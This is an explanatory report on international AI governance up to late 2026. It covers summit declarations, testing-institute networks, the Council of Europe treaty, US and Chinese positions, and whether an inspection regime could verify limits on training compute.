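In Seoul in May 2024, the United States joined nine other countries and the European Union in a declaration on safe, innovative and inclusive AI. Sixteen companies made a more specific promise to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below that level. On paper, this was the closest any summit came to a power to stop a release, but each company set its own limit and decided for itself whether a model had exceeded it.

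The Paris summit of February 2025 produced a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which about 60 countries and organizations signed, including China and India. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President J.D. Vance said at the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain refused partly because it thought the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address national security.

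In New Delhi a year later, Kratsios repeated that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States still endorsed the summit's declaration, as did more than 80 other countries. The endorsement conflicted little with Kratsios's position, because the declaration was voluntary, dealt mostly with spreading the benefits of AI, and gave no international body any say over American companies.

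### The institutes, the Hiroshima code and the European treaty

The most practical cooperation has probably been between the government institutes that test models. In November 2024 the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, hosted the first meeting of their international network in San Francisco. Its founding members were the European Union and nine countries, including Britain, Japan, Kenya and the United States, the first chair. The institutes run joint tests to compare methods. They have no authority over developers, and most can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them.

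The Trump administration stayed in the network. In late 2025 Britain became its coordinator, and the members dropped the word "safety" from its name, as the Commerce Department had done with its own institute that June.

The Group of Seven (G7), a club of large, rich democracies, published a code of conduct for AI developers on October 30, 2023, the same day Biden signed his executive order. The code is called the Hiroshima code, after the city where the leaders had met that May. Developers agree to eleven actions, such as testing models, reporting their limitations and protecting them from theft. The code is voluntary, and companies can publish reports on how they follow it. Officials updated the reporting system in May 2026, but the leaders' statements at the G7 summit in June did not mention it, Tanner and colleagues found.

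Only the Council of Europe has produced a binding treaty. The council is a human rights organization of 46 countries, separate from the European Union, and countries outside Europe can join the treaty. A country that ratifies it must make sure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, set up some form of independent oversight, and consider whether to ban particular uses. During the negotiations, the United States wanted countries to be able to exempt private companies. The final text lets each country choose how to deal with risks from companies, and exempts national security.

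The Biden administration signed the convention on September 5, 2024, the day it opened for signature. Signing does not bind the United States to the convention's main duties, and the Senate has never voted on it. Each member country enforces the convention at home, and the members meet to discuss how they are applying it, so ratification would not have created an international inspectorate.

### The Paris Call

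France tried a smaller group on November 9, 2026, when six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). It states that no country, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, the companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, and the promises include mechanisms for shutting systems down.

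The signatories also promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk, and the French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the call was too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

Google and Meta had signed Trump's accord six weeks earlier, as had OpenAI and Anthropic. All four accepted outside checks when the White House asked, but only two also accepted them when foreign governments asked. The difference may reflect how each company saw its relations with Washington.

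### What two administrations said

No Biden official is known to have endorsed an international agency with inspection powers. The administration wanted to get promises from companies first, then persuade other countries to build on them. When the White House announced the company commitments in July 2023, it said it would work with allies on "a strong international framework to govern the development and use of AI". In London on the first day of the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris called the commitments "an initial step toward a safer AI future with more to come". She added that, without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit before their customers' well-being. The Hiroshima code and the institutes' network both fit the administration's plan.

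Trump's officials objected to international control in principle. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, delivered in New Delhi, Kratsios (2026) argued that AI governance "must be local" because people in different countries have different needs. He thought that a focus on speculative risks would protect incumbents and shut out developing countries, and that centralized control would make it easier to use AI for tyranny. He also reversed the nuclear comparison, citing nuclear power as a warning about a useful technology that governments had "abandoned and left unrealized".

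The administration also believed that rivals could exploit international bodies. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, it criticized "burdensome regulations", vague codes of conduct and Chinese companies' influence on standards for facial recognition and surveillance, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

Some of these objections do not fit the bodies that the United States voted against. In February 2026 its representative told the UN not to "attempt to regulate or stifle" new technologies, but the scientific panel is not allowed to recommend policy, let alone regulate. But the advisers had written in 2024 that the panel could evolve as risks grew, and had sketched the agency that might follow. An administration that opposed the agency therefore had some reason to be wary of the panel as a first step toward it.

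The rejection was also less complete than Kratsios made it sound. In September 2025 the State Department told NBC News that it would "vigorously advocate" for approaches to international governance that promoted innovation and reflected American values (*U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*). The following June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he also said officials were discussing cooperation with other countries on cyberattacks, deepfakes and threats to infrastructure, and had not yet decided what to do.

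Like Biden, Trump built coalitions, though for trade and supply chains. By July 2026, 24 signatories had endorsed a nonbinding declaration under Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on chips, AI and rare earths. Participants in a July discussion, summarized by Tanner and colleagues, said many of the signatories wanted reassurance about access to American models. In February, Kratsios had promised partner countries secure infrastructure of their own, saying "They build it; it's yours", but in June the US government cut off all foreigners' access to Fable 5.

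### How much was American refusal to blame?

The UN's advisers found little support for an international agency in 2024, when the United States was signing nearly everything on offer, so the dates do not support the idea that Trump killed it. After outvoting the United States 117 to 2 in February 2026, the other countries could have opened talks on an inspectorate without it. They held a conference instead, and the governments that prepared for it asked first for help with capacity. Even the European Union, which has its own binding AI law, asked in its Geneva statement for credible, independent science and warned against a race to the bottom.

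Other governments may have asked for less because they expected Washington to refuse. About three-quarters of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers is in the United States, so an inspectorate that could not enter the country would now miss most of what it was meant to inspect. Participants in the July discussion agreed that American involvement would improve the odds of progress in any international forum. But if American refusal had been the main obstacle from the start, there would probably be a draft treaty that many countries supported and the United States blocked, and none is known. In 2024, governments had not wanted an inspectorate badly enough to find out whether the United States would join.

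| Body or text | Members | Powers | American role in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Publishes reports without policy recommendations | Voted against the appointments; an American expert is a member |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members; 163 countries attended in 2026 | Discussion; co-chairs write a summary | Called it an overreach, but sent an adviser |
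| AI summits | Varies with the host | Nonbinding declarations; voluntary company promises | Signed at Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi; refused in Paris |
| Network of testing institutes | Founded by nine countries and the European Union | Joint tests and research; none over developers | Member, through the Commerce Department's testing center |
| Hiroshima code | G7 governments and participating companies | Voluntary actions and public reports | G7 member; companies take part if they choose |
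| Council of Europe convention | Countries that ratify it, in Europe and beyond | Binding duties that each country enforces at home | Signed in 2024; not ratified |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Voluntary promises | Not a signatory; OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are |

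## Does rivalry with China rule out an international authority?

Many American opponents of an international authority point to China. Their argument has four premises:

1. If the United States limits its own developers, China will catch up.
2. China would not keep an agreement to accept the same limits.
3. Nobody could detect its cheating.
4. An authority that includes China is therefore unacceptable, and one that leaves China out is useless.

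Altman told Cruz in 2025 that America's lead was short, which is a version of the first premise. If all four premises are true, there is nothing to negotiate, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### How far behind is China?

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but that the United States would keep its lead in total computing power. The second forecast has held up better, since the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones in late 2026. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues guessed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States alone stopped advancing its AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

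The gap in computing power is much wider. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centers. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that it had the computing power of 81,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* shows that this is about four times as much as in June 2025. According to Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, it is still only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

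But a site of that size is big enough to train a frontier model. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second for each H100, Horinger's chips all working together would perform 10^26 operations in about 36 days, and Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than that. The shortage probably hurts Chinese developers more in running experiments before a big training run and in serving customers afterward.

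Huawei is unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI also compared supplies of high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component of AI chips. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and should have 11 times as much in 2028. But the computing power Nvidia gets from each gigabyte should grow from nearly 3 times Huawei's to 9 times. Multiplying these ratios puts Nvidia's total output of computing power at roughly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028.

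Whether limits would let China catch up depends mostly on how long they last. A six-month halt could use up a six-month lead, while a review before release uses up much less of it. GPT-5.6 reached the public twelve days late, and OpenAI could keep working on its next model in the meantime. American officials complain that Chinese developers use the outputs of advanced American models, according to DigitalToday, a South Korean technology site. If those outputs are an important source of Chinese progress, holding back an American model would slow some Chinese developers too. The first premise is therefore a good argument against a long American halt but a rather weak one against the licensing that Altman proposed in 2023.

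### Chips as leverage and as a grievance

The United States restricts exports of its best AI chips to China, so it could offer to relax the restrictions in exchange for inspections. Chinese developers would probably welcome the chips. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer to train on Western chips for at least the next few years.

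The Chinese government may value the offer less, because it wants a domestic chip industry. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, is the most advanced that China can buy with a license. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A generous offer would also shrink the American lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

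The restrictions also give China a reason to doubt American motives. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, announced a rule on November 15 meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around the restrictions by renting American chips in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centers now need a license to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also requires licenses for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Bessent's department helped write the rule, and it took effect four days after the announcement, on the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

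A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the United States meant to keep China behind no matter what China agreed to, as Soviet officials concluded about the Baruch Plan. The restrictions may also make an agreement harder to verify. American officials can trace many Nvidia chips through sales and export records, but Horinger runs on Huawei chips, and only China has good records of those.

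### Would China keep an agreement?

No AI agreement has yet required China to give anything up, so there is no direct record to judge by. The nearest comparison is discouraging. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security firms saw fewer such attacks for a while, but American officials later accused China of breaking the promise. China has also long resisted formal nuclear talks because its arsenal is far smaller than the American and Russian ones (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). China might refuse limits on AI for the same reason while it is behind.

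Arms control has never relied much on trust, though. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then secretly built an enormous germ weapons program. In 1987 it signed a treaty with the United States on intermediate-range missiles that let each side inspect the other's sites, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. The United States eventually accused Russia of breaking that treaty too, but the inspections had ended in 2001.

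China also has reason to wonder whether the United States would keep its word, since Trump quickly revoked Biden's AI order. Both countries would need to trust each other much less if inspectors could detect cheating.

### The talks so far

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. They issued no joint statement, and no second round followed under Biden. That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement gave neither country a way to check the other's compliance, but neither gave up much by agreeing, since neither was known to be planning to let AI make that decision.

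By the time Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Anthropic had announced Mythos, and White House officials accepted that they had more reason to talk to China about AI. China did not get the early access that let other organizations use the model to find their own weaknesses. DigitalToday reported that the two governments had discussed a no-blame hotline for AI incidents, and that China had proposed a formal dialogue led by Bessent and a Chinese vice finance minister, Liao Min. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) listed better communication about AI risks among the results of the year's first two summits, but the specific arrangements came at the second, in Washington in September.

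There, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except for the dialogue's name. The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and China called it the AI Dialogue, although the White House said Xi had accepted Trump's term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

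ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on November 10 Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share their methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, the governments still had not said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If a Chinese model broke into an American hospital's network during a test, a Chinese official could use the channel to warn Washington within hours. The official could also decide that the incident wasn't serious enough to report, and the United States would have no agreed definition of a reportable incident to cite in response.

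The Shenzhen summit on November 19 did not settle these details. Trump said that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed on military AI. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then said AI should not act alone in "major military actions". These promises differ, since a drone that chose its own target in a minor clash would break the first but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither government had explained how the pledge would work.

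Neither government is known to have published results from the round of dialogue due in November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. So far they have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but have accepted no limit on the models either country may build.

### Could inspectors detect cheating?

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. They therefore want to halt progress toward it, possibly for decades. Their proposed agreement, published in the proceedings of a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, is much stricter than anything Altman suggested, but it gives a good idea of what inspectors would have to check.

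The United States and China would lead the agreement and be the first members of its governing council. Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 operations. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. To enforce this, governments would find existing AI chips, record new ones as factories made them, and inspect every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025.

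These numbers fit together fairly well. At the speed used above, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations but almost five years to reach 10^24. So a cheater with one small hidden cluster could do some training that required approval, but would struggle to reach the banned level. Horinger could reach it in about nine hours. An annual visit would be useless there, so the plan gives inspectors continuing physical access to the chips.

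Horinger also shows how much outsiders can already detect. Epoch AI used satellite images of the site's cooling equipment, together with company disclosures and other data, to estimate when each building opened and how much computing power it held. If a private group can do this, intelligence agencies can presumably do better. But Huawei was not trying to hide the site, and satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering questions with an old one.

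| Part of the agreement | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training runs | US state laws that apply above 10^26 operations | Any international limit |
| Tracking of chips | Export records; satellite estimates of large sites | A shared register that includes Chinese-made chips |
| Inspection of data centers | Experience from nuclear inspections | A legal right of entry; tamper-resistant monitoring built into chips |
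| Limits on research | Secrecy rules for nuclear research | An agreed definition of dangerous AI research; a tested way to enforce it |

The limits on research are the hardest part to accept and to verify. Scher and colleagues include them because better algorithms weaken any limit or threshold based on computing. They cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about two after two years, and eventually inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the research behind that estimate, the transformer, the design used in today's chatbots, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2.

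They think perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and use intelligence agencies to watch for secret projects. This might catch a large program, but it seems much less likely to catch five researchers who find a better training method and test it on a few chips. Governments would also have to monitor scientists who had done nothing wrong, and the authors concede that an authoritarian state could abuse such powers.

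An authority that licensed models would not need to ban research, but its inspectors would probably need to see more of a company's secrets than inspectors enforcing a halt. A halt makes any very large training run a violation, whatever the model is for. Licensing may allow such a run, so inspectors would have to confirm that the developer ran the required tests on the same model it later used.

Detection also has to lead to a response. The plan relies on sanctions and chip restrictions and allows governments to go further if those fail. This might work against a small country. If the violator were the United States or China, the other would have to confront it directly, and the council would be little help because both would sit on it.

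The third premise is therefore too strong. Inspectors could probably detect a secret project that needed tens of thousands of chips if they could enter data centers. They could not reliably detect research or small training runs, which become more important as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues believe their plan would work if governments adopted it now, but they think waiting will make it less effective and the political will does not yet exist.

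### With China or without it

An authority without China could still be useful, because most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers is in the United States. Testing American models would reduce some risks even if China did nothing. It would not affect Chinese models that anyone can download, and Bessent says that attackers already use dangerous Chinese models. A long halt, however, would need almost every country to take part. Scher and colleagues expect that even a halt by both the United States and China would last only a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up.

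China could also join an authority without giving foreigners access to everything. In May 2026, just before the Beijing summit, OpenAI's vice president for global policy, Chris Lehane, urged the United States to lead a global body that included China. DigitalToday reported that it would connect CAISI with other countries' AI safety agencies. Lehane cited the IAEA as a model, as Altman had in 2023, but the network of national regulators he described is closer to the existing network of testing institutes, which began without China. Such a network would be easier for both governments to accept because each could inspect its own companies itself, though each would have to trust the other's results.

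China has founded its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The organization is independent of the UN, although Guterres attended the signing. The next day Xi promised 5,000 places in AI training programs over five years, mainly for developing countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). China ratified the agreement in November, when the organization had 38 founding members, according to Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a blog post about a Foreign Ministry briefing.

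The organization's stated aims include "global governance" of AI, but the Foreign Ministry said its work would focus on practical cooperation and on building skills and resources in poorer countries. Neither the stated aims nor the ministry's description mentions inspecting developers or limiting what they build. Beijing could design this organization as it chose and is not known to have proposed such powers for it. This is further evidence that American opposition was not the only obstacle to an AI inspectorate.
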